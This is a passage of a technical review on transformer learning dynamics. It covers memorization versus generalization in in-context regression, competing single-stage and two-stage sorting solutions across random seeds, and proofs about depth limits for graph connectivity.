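Suppose the coefficients come from a fixed set w₁, …, w_M, all equally likely, and the noise has variance σ². The Bayes-optimal estimate is then a weighted average of the set:

ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, where pᵢ is proportional to exp[−Σⱼ(yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² ÷ 2σ²].

The weights pᵢ add up to 1, and a task gets more weight the better it fits the examples in the prompt. This is the memorizing predictor. If the coefficients come from a standard normal distribution instead, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the Bayes-optimal estimate is ridge regression:

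ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression contains no information about particular tasks. A network could compute it by any of several iterative methods, but these experiments ask only which of the two estimates the network's answers resemble.

The simplest case has two training tasks, w = +1 and w = −1, with σ² = 1. The prompt has one example, x = 1 and y = 0.5. Task +1 misses y by 0.5, so its weight is proportional to e^(−0.125) = 0.882. Task −1 misses by 1.5, so its weight is proportional to e^(−1.125) = 0.325. The memorizing estimate is (0.882 − 0.325)/(0.882 + 0.325) = 0.46, and the ridge estimate is 0.5/(1 + 1) = 0.25.

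Each predictor is better on its own distribution. These are the average squared errors in w after one example at x = 1:

| Predictor | w is +1 or −1 | w is normally distributed |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Ridge | 0.50 | 0.50 |

On a new task, more examples can make the memorizing predictor worse. If ten examples at x = 1 all have y = 0.5, the true coefficient is probably close to 0.5, and ridge gives 0.45. The memorizing predictor gives weight only to coefficients of +1 and −1, so its estimate rises above 0.999.

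### The task-diversity threshold

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) measured which predictor a transformer comes to resemble. They drew M lists of eight coefficients from a normal distribution and built every training prompt from one of them, with fresh inputs and noise each time. Prompts had up to 16 examples, and the noise variance was 0.25.

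With up to about 64 training tasks, an eight-layer transformer matched the memorizing predictor, doing very well on those tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved toward those of ridge regression. The memorizing predictor also approaches ridge regression as the number of tasks grows, because the stored tasks cover the normal distribution more densely, but the transformer did so with far fewer tasks.

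Raventós and colleagues gave the network more training prompts per task to find the point where its behavior changes. More practice on the same tasks should favor memorizing, and it did up to a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Above this task-diversity threshold, extra prompts instead brought the network closer to ridge. The threshold was the same whether they added prompts by using larger batches or by training for longer.

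A network beyond the threshold isn't optimal for its training data. For any finite set of tasks, the memorizing predictor has the lowest possible training loss, and the network's loss stayed above that minimum. At the threshold, the memorizing predictor was still clearly worse than ridge on new tasks, so the two predictors still differed.

Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network was memorizing tasks but couldn't store so many precisely. They compared it with a predictor that blurred each stored task into a small bell curve, using the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. At intermediate numbers of tasks, the network still did better than this predictor.

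The threshold also depends on the network and the problem. It fell between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks for a smaller, four-layer transformer. The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32. Weight decay lowered it but also somewhat reduced accuracy.

### Transient generalization

A network can also learn the general rule and later lose it. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each prompt contained one unlabeled image and eight labeled ones, three of which showed the same character as the unlabeled image. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could either copy the label from the prompt or store it in its weights.

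To tell these strategies apart, Singh and colleagues randomly reassigned the labels in test prompts so that only copying would work. Accuracy on this test rose and then fell, while the training loss kept going down. An earlier study with the same set-up had stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked, whereas Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million. Accuracy declined more slowly with more characters, and a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the decline. The researchers describe the effect as roughly the opposite of grokking, in which a general solution replaces a memorized one.

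*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) tracks the same change in regression. With 16 to 128 training tasks, its two-layer transformers approached ridge regression and then turned to memorizing the tasks. With 362 or more, they stayed at ridge regression until training ended. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds a similar split in a simplified model, where the test loss rises during training with 10 tasks and falls steadily with 100.

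The general solution may partly remain after the network switches to memorization. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) reports that removing memorized information from a trained regression transformer improved its predictions on new tasks, closing about half the gap to the best performance it had reached earlier in training.

### Weighing loss against complexity

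It isn't surprising that training ends at the predictor with the lower loss. The puzzle is why a network first learns the other one. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, propose that training balances how well a strategy fits the data against how complex it is. They trained transformers on D tasks for N steps in three settings:

- **Balls and urns.** The network sees balls drawn from one of D urns and predicts the type of the next ball. The memorizing predictor works out which of the known urns is in use. The generalizing predictor counts the balls of each type and adds one to each count, as in Laplace's rule.
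- **Linear regression.** The predictors are the two described above.
- **Classification.** The prompt lists items with labels, then a noisy version of one of them without its label. The memorizing predictor compares this last item with stored training items and ignores the rest of the prompt. The generalizing predictor copies labels from similar items in the prompt.

To place a network between the memorizing predictor M and the generalizing predictor G, they compared its predictions h with both, using a distance d:

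relative distance = ½ × {1 + [d(h, G) − d(h, M)] ÷ d(G, M)}.

This score is 0 when the network's predictions equal G's and 1 when they equal M's. A network far from both can also score 0.5, so they checked the absolute distances as well. In all three settings, adding tasks moved the networks toward G, and at intermediate numbers of tasks, longer training moved them toward M.

Their model treats the network as a Bayesian learner that is unsure which predictor to use. Its log odds in favor of memorizing are

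η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β).

The first term is the evidence from training. ΔL is G's average loss on the training tasks minus M's. An ideal Bayesian learner would count every training sequence in full, so its evidence would grow in proportion to N. Networks learn less efficiently, and their loss typically falls as a power of training time, so in the model the evidence grows as N^(1−α) instead. The constant γ sets the scale.

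The second term penalizes complexity. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the two predictors, and β adjusts how heavily complexity counts. M has to store every task, so K_M grows with D, while K_G stays the same.

The model gives M a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−η)) and G the rest, and predicts that the network's output will be the weighted average of the two. When memorizing is the more complex strategy, the penalty outweighs the evidence early in training, so the network generalizes. The evidence keeps growing while the penalty doesn't, so the network eventually memorizes. The switch comes when η is zero, at

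N* = [ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β) ÷ (γΔL)]^(1/(1−α)).

Adding tasks raises K_M. It also shrinks ΔL, because the two predictors become more alike. Both changes delay the switch, and the exponent magnifies their effects. If α is 0.5, doubling the penalty makes the switch take four times as long, and doubling the penalty while halving ΔL makes it take sixteen times as long.

Wurgaft and colleagues therefore predicted that N* would grow faster than linearly with the number of tasks. They tested this on balls and urns with up to 512 urns, training the largest case for 10 million steps. N* did grow faster than linearly, although in the last two cases the networks moved toward memorizing more slowly than the model predicted.

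### How strong the case for rationality is

Raventós and colleagues called the general solution "non-Bayesian" because it isn't optimal for the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that it can be optimal for a learner that prefers simple strategies and uses data inefficiently. They call this behavior rational in the cognitive science sense, meaning that the learner does as well as its limits allow. The significance of this claim depends on how they established those limits.

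They fitted only α, β and γ, and calculated the losses and complexities separately. Each set of three numbers had to describe 11 training runs with different numbers of tasks, at many points in training. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them on 80% of these conditions and held out the other 20%. They report a close match on both parts. Over 72 sets of runs, with different network widths, prompt lengths and problem sizes, the averages were:

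| Setting | Measure of match | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Share of variance explained (R²) | 0.97 |
| Classification | Agreement with the network's answers | 0.92 |
| Balls and urns | Rank correlation | 0.97 |

This is impressive for three parameters, since an earlier method that fits the mixture separately for every condition would often need more than 900. But the held-out conditions came from the same grid of task counts and training times as the fitted ones, so they mostly test whether the model can interpolate between conditions. The predictions also cover only prompts built from the training tasks, and Wurgaft and colleagues leave the harder case of new tasks for later work.

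The measure of complexity is the weakest part. Ideally, it would be the length of the shortest program for each predictor, but no procedure can compute that in general. Wurgaft and colleagues instead wrote each predictor in Python, compressed the code and any stored tasks together with each of four standard compression tools, and used the smallest file size. However, a short Python program isn't necessarily easy for a transformer to carry out. In three classification conditions, the networks memorized small sets of items much more readily than expected from the file sizes, and Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five to improve the fit.

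The exponent β also corrects for some of the mismatch. Without it, the model penalized complexity far too heavily. The fitted value of β fell as the networks got wider, which may mean that complex strategies are easier for larger networks, as Wurgaft and colleagues suggest. But they inferred the strength of the simplicity preference from the behavior it is supposed to explain.

Carroll and colleagues had already proposed a similar tradeoff and measured complexity directly from the trained networks. They shifted the weights slightly at random and recorded how much the loss rose. They counted a solution as simple if many such shifts raised the loss very little. The complexity of the memorizing networks increased with the number of tasks and overtook that of ridge at about the point where transient generalization began, as the theory requires. But above 32 tasks, the memorizing networks' complexity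 unexpectedly leveled off.

Some results also depart directly from the model. Networks trained at a constant learning rate often leveled off before they had fully switched to memorizing. Gradually lowering the rate helped, but in one regression experiment it worked with 500 warm-up steps and failed with 5,000. The model also excludes the start of training, when a regression network may predict the average, an even simpler strategy than ridge.

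The theory does not always predict faster-than-linear growth, because its formula gives slower growth for some values of α and β if ΔL barely changes. Raventós and colleagues found that the step at which a small transformer came *closest* to ridge grew only as about M^0.47. This doesn't contradict the later result, which concerns the halfway point between the two predictors, but the two moments clearly scale differently with M.

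The model is a good, compact description of when these networks switch, but it is much weaker evidence that training performs anything like Bayesian inference.

### Whether memorizing always wins

According to the formula, networks eventually memorize whenever memorizing has a lower training loss, which it does for any finite set of tasks. The threshold that Raventós and colleagues found would then only mark the number of tasks above which the switch to memorizing takes too long to observe. In support, Wurgaft and colleagues cite regression networks trained on 256 and 512 tasks, which were still getting closer to ridge after 100,000 steps but were approaching the memorizing predictor faster. This is suggestive, but the networks hadn't yet switched. Carroll and colleagues' theory also implies that networks should always switch from ridge to memorizing, and they couldn't explain why theirs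 didn't when trained on many tasks.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found evidence for a real limit on how many tasks a network can memorize. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K Markov chains, in which each symbol depends only on the one before. Networks generalized before memorizing only when K exceeded about 94. The time they then took to start memorizing grew as 1/(7,000 − K)², which would make it 36 times as long for 6,000 chains as for 1,000, and infinite at 7,000. Gibson and colleagues attribute the limit to the network's capacity to store and retrieve chains. The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation, but it agreed with a separate estimate based on the share of chains that networks had memorized.

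Gibson and colleagues also traced the two strategies to different circuits. The generalizing circuit finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and looks up which symbols followed them. The memorizing circuit averages information about neighboring symbols into a summary that identifies the chain. When they replaced this summary with one from another chain, the network made predictions for that chain instead.

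The lower limit of 94 chains seems to depend on which circuit forms first. Slowing the growth of the generalizing circuit roughly doubled the limit without changing the architecture or the data. The loss–complexity formula has no term for the order in which circuits form. It also can't explain why, among networks trained on the same 94 chains with different seeds, some soon generalized and the rest never did.

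Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, explain transient generalization without appealing to competing circuits. They studied kernel regression, which fits a weighted sum of fixed features, and showed that it learns simple polynomial parts of the memorizing predictor before complicated ones. The simple parts happen to be close to ridge regression.

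The two-task example shows why. At x = 1, the memorizing estimate is a curved function of y, tanh(y). A learner that can only multiply y by a constant does best with ½, because wy averages 1 and y² averages 2 over the two training tasks. The result, y/2, is the ridge estimate. The best straight-line rule depends only on the mean and variance of the tasks, which here match those of the normal distribution. The learner generalizes because it hasn't yet fitted the details that distinguish +1 and −1 from a normal distribution.

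On this account, the number of tasks matters mainly because larger random samples look more like a bell curve. Turnbull and Simon tested this on 12-layer transformers with 256 tasks each time, changing only how the tasks were distributed. With ordinary random tasks, the networks generalized and then memorized. When Turnbull and Simon reduced the fourth cumulant, a measure of how far a distribution's shape departs from a bell curve, memorizing began later. When they removed it, the network kept generalizing throughout training.

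Their theory covers only regression with normally distributed inputs, so it may not apply to the abrupt changes that Gibson and colleagues saw in Markov chains. In a regression with three coefficients, a network with fixed features learned to solve new tasks almost perfectly from just four training tasks, chosen to match the mean and variance of the normal distribution. It still hadn't memorized those four tasks after a billion training samples.

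## Evidence from repeated training runs: sorting

Networks trained on the same data can learn different things depending on the random seed, as Gibson and colleagues found with Markov chains. Sorting is a good task for studying this effect because small networks learn it quickly, so researchers can train the same network a hundred times from different starting weights and compare the results.

### The fewest comparisons

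Sixteen different numbers can come in 16! orders, or about 21 trillion. Comparing two numbers has two possible outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders. Sorting 16 numbers therefore takes at least log₂(16!) ≈ 44.25 comparisons in the worst case, which rounds up to 45. The true minimum is 46. Stober and Weiß proved by exhaustive computer search that 45 comparisons aren't enough (*Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements*, 2022), and a method from 1959 never needs more than 46.

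A transformer that writes out the sorted list does far more work. An attention head scores all 16 inputs at each of the 16 output steps, for a total of 256 scores. It computes the 16 scores for each step in parallel, and during training it computes all 256 at once because the correct output is already available.

Training doesn't penalize the number of scores, because the loss depends only on the answers. Changing the weights couldn't reduce that number anyway, since the network carries out the same multiplications whatever its weights are. The minimum of 46 applies only to methods that learn about the numbers by comparing them. A network whose inputs always come from the same 128 symbols could avoid comparisons by marking which symbols are present and reading them off in a fixed order.

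### When steps have a cost

Researchers can train a network for efficiency with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded actions more likely. In *Strong Generalization and Efficiency in Neural Programs*, Li, Gimeno and colleagues (2020) trained a network to sort by issuing instructions such as "swap these neighbors". The network learned partly by imitating a handwritten method, and it also received a fixed penalty for every step. After training, it used fewer operations than their handwritten quick sort, a standard fast method, even on lists much longer than those in training.

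In *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model had to sort hidden numbers using only "compare" and "swap" commands, with a penalty for using too many. It sorted every list of four numbers correctly and averaged 1.917 swaps, the lowest possible. It was less efficient with comparisons, averaging 5.708. The best method averages 4.667, insertion sort (a simple textbook method) averages 4.917, and comparing every pair takes 6. Yue and colleagues call the model's method close to optimal in comparisons, but this fits only a version averaging 4.833, which they made by removing redundant comparisons themselves.

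In *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model*, Bhalla, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained 475 small transformers to sort six or eight numbers by swapping neighbors. Training slightly favored shorter routes to a sorted list, although the paper describes the reward as depending only on whether the list was sorted. Each swap that didn't finish the sort reduced the reward by 0.001, and training discounted later rewards by 1% per step. A wasted swap has to be undone, so it adds two swaps to the route and lowers the reward by about 2%.

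Swapping two neighbors that are in the wrong order fixes exactly one out-of-order pair, so a network that makes only such swaps sorts the list in the fewest neighbor swaps possible. Among networks with more than 16 numbers per token, 99.2% of those trained on six-number lists did this, but only 37.4% of those trained on eight-number lists. This is weak evidence that networks learn efficient methods without being rewarded for efficiency, because the reward slightly favored such methods and because bubble sort, one of the simplest sorting methods, also makes only such swaps.

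### Attending to the next larger number

A single attention layer can sort a list without repeats by finding the next larger number at every step. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) studied a one-layer network with two heads and no MLP, trained on lists of ten numbers from 0 to 50. After writing 10, the network gives its highest attention scores to numbers just above 10 and lower scores to larger ones. If the input also contains 12 and 15, it attends more to 12 and copies it to the output. To begin sorting, the network attends from a separator after the input to the smallest number.

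The two heads at first handled overlapping sets of numbers. Later they divided the numbers into separate ranges, and the network became simpler by the measure that Carroll and colleagues used. The division also appeared without weight decay.

Urdshals and Urdshals traced the division of labor between the heads to the gaps between neighboring numbers in the sorted lists. When they trained on lists with smaller, less varied gaps, one head copied every number while the other weakened the copying. Removing the second head didn't change accuracy, though it raised the loss slightly. When the gaps varied even less, one head nearly switched off.

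Small gaps between numbers require attention scores that fall steeply, because the scores of 12 and 15, for example, differ by roughly the slope times 3. Across training sets whose average gaps differed more than tenfold, the slope times the average gap stayed roughly constant. Urdshals and Urdshals conclude that networks learn to separate neighboring numbers well enough for typical training lists and then stop improving. They didn't test this by changing the slopes directly, but it would explain why a network could fail on lists with unusually close numbers.

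Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, found a similar procedure with a different method. They translate a network's weights into a program in a version of RASP, a language for describing transformer computations, and then delete every part that isn't needed. The program from a sorting network first weights the smallest number above the current one most heavily, then sharpens this weighting into a single choice. If no number is larger, attention spreads out, and this makes the program stop.

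### One task, two solutions

One attention layer is enough for this sorting task. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) examined what networks do with a second. They trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer to sort 16 different numbers drawn at random from 1 to N, where N was usually 128 or 256. The networks received no information about the positions of the numbers. Each run lasted 60,000 steps, with 4,096 new lists per step. All runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights.

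The networks learned to sort 16 numbers perfectly. Gatmiry and colleagues then removed only the second attention layer from each one. Accuracy stayed at 100% in some networks and fell to about zero in the others, with almost nothing in between. The researchers call the first kind *single-stage* and the second *two-stage*. Removing the first attention layer instead broke every network.

In a single-stage network, attention goes mostly to the next larger number but also to several numbers above it. The network can give the right answer even when attention favors the wrong number. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that attention selects a few candidates and that the MLPs choose among them.

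The two kinds of network look the same on short lists. Two-stage networks sorted lists of every length up to N almost perfectly, although they had trained on only 16 numbers. Single-stage networks failed on long lists.

### Why longer lists are harder

Earlier sorting networks had also failed on long lists. *Neural Execution Engines* (2020) reports that a transformer trained on lists of up to eight numbers was right less than 10% of the time on lists of 100. Its attention became blurred, and the transformer often repeated the same number.

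Some blurring is unavoidable with softmax. Suppose that, in a list of n numbers, the right number's score is 5 higher than every other number's. Its share of attention is e⁵/(e⁵ + n − 1), which is 91% with 16 numbers but 37% with 256. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that whenever the scores stay within fixed limits, every item's share must shrink toward zero as the list grows.

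The numbers also get closer together. K different numbers between 1 and N divide the distance from 0 to N + 1 into K + 1 gaps. In a random list all these gaps have the same average size, so the average is (N + 1)/(K + 1). The chance that a particular gap is exactly 1 is K/N, and the chance that three particular gaps all are is K(K − 1)(K − 2) ÷ [N(N − 1)(N − 2)]. For N = 256:

| Length of list, K | Average gap | Chance that the next gap is 1 | Chance that the next three gaps are all 1 |
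|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% | 0.02% |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25% | 1.5% |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% | 12% |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |

A single close pair is fairly common in training, so a network with perfect accuracy on 16 numbers must usually handle one. Runs of close numbers are very rare, so a network that does badly on them barely raises its training loss. Gatmiry and colleagues confirmed this weakness by giving the networks shuffled runs of consecutive numbers. Two-stage networks could sort these lists, but single-stage networks couldn't, even when the lists had only 16 numbers.

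### How the second layer helps

Gatmiry and colleagues offer two explanations, and the evidence for the first is stronger.

In most two-stage networks, the first attention layer handles small gaps between one number and the next. Without the second attention layer, these networks failed on ordinary lists but still answered perfectly whenever the next number was exactly 1 higher. A minority of two-stage networks failed even at a gap of 1 when the second layer was removed.

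They also tested the division by intervening on 23 two-stage networks. In one test they forced the second layer to attend to a number they chose. In another they redirected the first layer's attention, but only along the path that bypasses the second layer. At gaps of 20 or more, redirecting the second layer almost always changed the answer to the chosen number, and redirecting the first almost never did. At a gap of 1, either intervention could change the answer to the chosen number, but results varied widely between seeds.

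At ordinary gaps, the first layer of a two-stage network attends most to the correct number about 86% of the time, and the second layer about 99.5%. Gatmiry and colleagues propose that the first layer gives the second a rough upper limit. A single layer has to rank all the numbers above the current one, while a second layer with this limit needs to rank only those between the current number and the limit.

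To test this, they set the current number to 250 and forced the first layer to attend to various larger numbers. The second layer's preferred number usually lay between 250 and the forced number, and it rose with the forced number until it leveled off near 300. But this pattern did not hold when the forced number was very close to 250. The hint therefore can't explain success on the longest lists, where almost every gap is tiny. The explanation for those lists depends instead on the first layer's ability to handle close numbers.

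Two-stage networks also spread their attention less. On lists of 16 numbers, the first layer of a single-stage network gave more than 4% of its attention to each of about 3.6 numbers, compared with 1.5 for either layer of a two-stage network. On lists of 128, the first layer gave that much attention to each of 8.7 numbers in single-stage networks and 3.1 in two-stage ones.

### Limits of the two-stage solution

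Even the two-stage solution isn't an exact algorithm. Gatmiry and colleagues built lists with one large gap and tested whether the networks could jump across it. Every network they tried succeeded up to some gap size and then failed abruptly. Two-stage networks usually managed larger gaps than single-stage ones, but both kinds are heuristics tuned to the gaps in their training data. The two-stage heuristic works on more of the lists that random sampling produces.

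Training on longer lists changed which inputs the networks failed on. Single-stage networks trained on 64 numbers sorted consecutive runs perfectly, because they had seen many small gaps, but networks trained on longer lists failed at smaller jumps. When Gatmiry and colleagues trained on lists of only four numbers, even two-stage networks varied widely in how well they handled longer lists. Those whose first layer attended more to the input at a gap of 1 did better, with a correlation of 0.77, which supports the division-of-labor account.

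The failure of single-stage networks also depends on having only one head per layer. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two heads, every network handled longer lists, including single-stage networks and those with only one layer. A second head therefore helps as much as a second layer, so generalizing to longer lists doesn't require more layers. Two attention patterns may be enough, whether they operate in parallel or in sequence.

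Changing how attention works can remove the difficulty more directly. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) studies a related task, finding the item with the highest priority in a set. A published softmax network was right on 22.6% of sets with 4,096 items. The paper's redesigned layer compares priorities directly and selects a single item. After training on sets of 5 to 16 items, it was wrong on no more than 0.05% of sets, even those with 16,384 items. This held for all ten seeds, so a suitable architecture can make the seed nearly irrelevant.

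### What selects the solution

When both layers' starting weights had a spread of 0.01, 26% of 100 seeds led to two-stage networks. Gatmiry and colleagues then changed the spread in one layer at a time, again with 100 seeds each:

| Spread in layer 1 | Spread in layer 2 | Two-stage networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 26% |
| 0.010 | 0.013 | 100% |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0% |

They suggest that a layer with larger starting weights receives larger gradients and develops structure sooner. If the first layer learns to sort before the second becomes useful, the loss is already low and there is little pressure to use the second. In single-stage networks, the second layer almost never attends to the number the network then predicts, which fits this account. But they didn't track the layers during training to confirm the order.

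Steering had side effects, as some networks with larger weights in the second layer relied too heavily on that layer and did worse on long lists, even though they counted as two-stage. Changing the spread of both layers' starting weights together had a less regular effect. With very small starting weights, the two solutions were about equally common, and with very large ones nearly every network was single-stage. In between, the more common solution switched back and forth.

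Networks were also more likely to be two-stage when the task was harder. With numbers from 1 to 64, nearly all networks were single-stage, and with numbers up to 512, most were two-stage. Wider networks, which keep a longer list of numbers for each token, were less likely to be two-stage. With N = 256, every network of width 32 was two-stage and none of width 80 was. Gatmiry and colleagues conclude that networks tend to use the second layer when the task is hard for their size. A wider network can therefore do worse on long lists, because it can reach perfect training accuracy without the second layer.

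### When the simpler solution is better

The same design gave the opposite result on a simpler task, finding the smallest of 16 numbers that ranged from 1 to 4,096 and could repeat. Networks again split into single-stage and two-stage solutions, but the single-stage ones did better on longer lists.

Two-stage networks perform worse when many numbers are close to the minimum. A random list of 16 has, on average, fewer than one other number within 100 of the minimum, while a list of 1,024 has about 25. Single-stage networks handle these close numbers better but repeated numbers worse, because n copies of the second-smallest number each receive attention. For the minimum to receive more than all of them together, its score must exceed theirs by at least ln n, or about 2.3 for ten copies. Gatmiry and colleagues haven't worked out the steps of these solutions as they did for sorting, so it is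 still unclear why the second layer hurts performance.

A third task was making change. The network received eight coin values and an amount, and had to repeatedly subtract the largest coin that fit, writing down the amount left after each step. This greedy rule doesn't always use the fewest coins. With coins of 1, 5 and 12, it makes 15 as 12 + 1 + 1 + 1, although three 5s would do. Training rewarded the greedy answers, so a network that learned the task perfectly would still sometimes use more coins than necessary.

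On this task, the networks' dependence on the second layer varied more continuously. Networks that depended on it more tended to do better with larger sets of coins, but the link was weaker than in sorting.

The number of layers a solution uses therefore doesn't predict how well it generalizes. On sorting and minimum-finding, generalization seems to depend on whether the inputs a solution handles badly become more common as lists grow. The three tasks can't show how often training produces both kinds of solution, because Gatmiry and colleagues chose the number ranges and starting weights for the two additional tasks so that both would appear.

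### What many runs can show

A detailed study of one network can show how it works, but not how often training leads to the same solution. Urdshals and Urdshals checked three seeds for their main network. If a solution appears in 26% of runs, three runs will all miss it 41% of the time, and ten runs will all miss it 5% of the time. Selection can hide variation too. For each task, Huang and colleagues kept the network that did best on long inputs, so their sorting program shows what training can produce but not how reliably. Even if only 99% of runs produced two-stage networks, a set of 100 runs would produce nothing else more than a third of the time.

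Training a network many times can also show that the random seed barely matters. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used their understanding of a small transformer that finds the largest number in a list to prove minimum levels of accuracy. Their proof methods worked on networks trained from 151 random seeds.

When outcomes fall into separate groups, the average can match almost none of the networks. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. As the networks got larger, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Someone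 who trained only one network of each size could easily see a jump and wrongly conclude that the ability first becomes possible at that size.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in language models. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer, then continued training on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. With one such mixture, 80 runs of a 0.5-billion-parameter model divided into those that learned to answer in the required format and those that didn't, while all 80 runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned it. Variation between seeds can therefore disappear as models get larger, at least for an ability this simple.

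Repeated runs can also identify causes. Gatmiry and colleagues kept the data and their order fixed, so the differences between their networks must come from the starting weights. They could then produce either solution on purpose. But their removal test only shows which layers a network needs, and networks that need the same layers may still work differently. Among four-layer networks with equal starting scales, some needed two attention layers, some three and some all four, and all handled longer lists. A brief look inside the deeper solutions found neither a clear division of labor by gap size nor a search that narrowed from layer to layer.

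## Evidence from proofs about training: graph connectivity and depth-first search

A proof about training can cover every run that meets its assumptions and can identify what in the data decides the outcome, whereas training a network from a hundred seeds shows how often a solution appears in one set-up. Researchers have published such proofs for two graph tasks, connectivity and depth-first search, and both results depend heavily on their assumptions.

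A graph is a set of nodes, some pairs of which are joined by edges. Two nodes are connected if a route along edges leads from one to the other, and a component is a group of nodes that are all connected to one another. The distance between two connected nodes is the number of edges on the shortest route. In the connectivity task, a network receives a graph and must decide which pairs of nodes are connected.

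### An exact method and a heuristic

The input is a matrix A with one row and one column per node. An entry is 1 if the two nodes share an edge or are the same node, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying A by itself counts walks. The entry for nodes i and j in Aᵏ is the number of ways to get from i to j in k steps, where staying put counts as a step. For four nodes in a line, 1–2–3–4, the walks from node 1 are:

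| Power | To node 1 | To node 2 | To node 3 | To node 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A² | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A³ | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Node 4 is three edges away, so its entry first becomes positive in A³. It stays positive in all higher powers because a walk can stay at the same node for a step. Connected nodes in a graph with n nodes are at most n − 1 edges apart, so checking which entries of Aⁿ⁻¹ are positive is an exact algorithm for finding the connected pairs.

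A much simpler heuristic is to guess that two nodes are connected when both have many neighbors. In a random graph, such nodes usually belong to the same large component. The guess fails on two separate cliques, which are groups where every node has an edge to every other. With ten nodes in each clique, every node has nine neighbors, but 100 of the 190 pairs are unconnected.

### Good on random graphs, bad on two chains

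Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained a two-layer transformer on a billion random 20-node graphs. Each pair of nodes had an 8% chance of being joined by an edge. More than 10⁵⁷ such graphs are possible, so the network couldn't have memorized them all.

A graph counted as correct only if the network was right about every pair of nodes. The network was nearly perfect on new random graphs, but it scored close to zero on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains or two separate ten-node cliques. Adding layers and searching widely over training settings didn't help.

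The network probably combines part of the exact method with a shortcut that fails on unusual graphs. It can't rely only on counting neighbors, because the average node in these random graphs has only about 1.5 of them. Many connected and unconnected pairs therefore have the same counts, and a counting rule would often get at least one pair wrong.

### How far each layer can reach

One possible explanation is that two layers are too few. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that transformers can solve connectivity if their depth grows with the logarithm of the number of nodes. It also proves that, if some common conjectures in complexity theory hold, no fixed depth is enough for graphs of every size. But the construction needs 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers for n nodes, which is 28 layers for 20 nodes, so it doesn't show what two layers can do.

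Ye and colleagues found an exact limit for a simplified network called a disentangled transformer. It has no MLPs, and its attention uses ReLU instead of softmax. Each attention layer appends its output to a node's earlier results instead of summing them, so later layers can read each result separately.

In this network, each layer can triple the distance covered. Suppose every node's list marks all nodes within distance m. Attention compares two nodes' lists and gives a positive score if they share a marked node, which can happen only if the nodes are at most 2m apart. The first node then copies the second node's list, which extends m further. In the four-node line, node 1 starts with marks for nodes 1 and 2, and node 3 with marks for nodes 2, 3 and 4. Both lists mark node 2, so node 1 copies node 3's list, including the mark for node 4. In matrix terms, the layer has computed A × A × A.

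Graph neural networks, which pass information only along edges, spread it much more slowly than transformers do. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) attributes the transformer's advantage to attention, which can link nodes that share no edge.

The diameter of a graph is the largest distance between any two connected nodes. Ye and colleagues proved that an L-layer disentangled transformer can be right on every graph with diameter up to 3^L. They also proved that if the transformer's weights are nonnegative and the graphs are large enough, it must fail on some graph with diameter 3^L + 1. Under these conditions, the largest diameter it can always handle is 3 with one layer, 9 with two and 27 with three.

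The proof of the upper limit covers two kinds of network. The first kind gives a positive score to an unconnected pair in at least one graph. A few nodes are enough to cause that error, so a graph can contain them alongside a long chain. The error persists there because nonnegative weights can't cancel a positive score. The second kind never makes this error, but the distance its marks spread can at most triple with each layer, so it misses a pair at distance 3^L + 1.

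The upper limit held even when Ye and colleagues trained disentangled transformers whose weights could be negative, as they can be in ordinary networks. Two-layer networks were at least 99% accurate on pairs up to distance 9, and three-layer networks were at least 99% accurate up to distance 27. Both became unreliable beyond those distances. A more standard two-layer transformer also reached its limit at 9.

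Two chains of ten nodes each have a diameter of 9, so two layers are enough to solve them. The failure must therefore come from training.

### Algorithmic and heuristic channels

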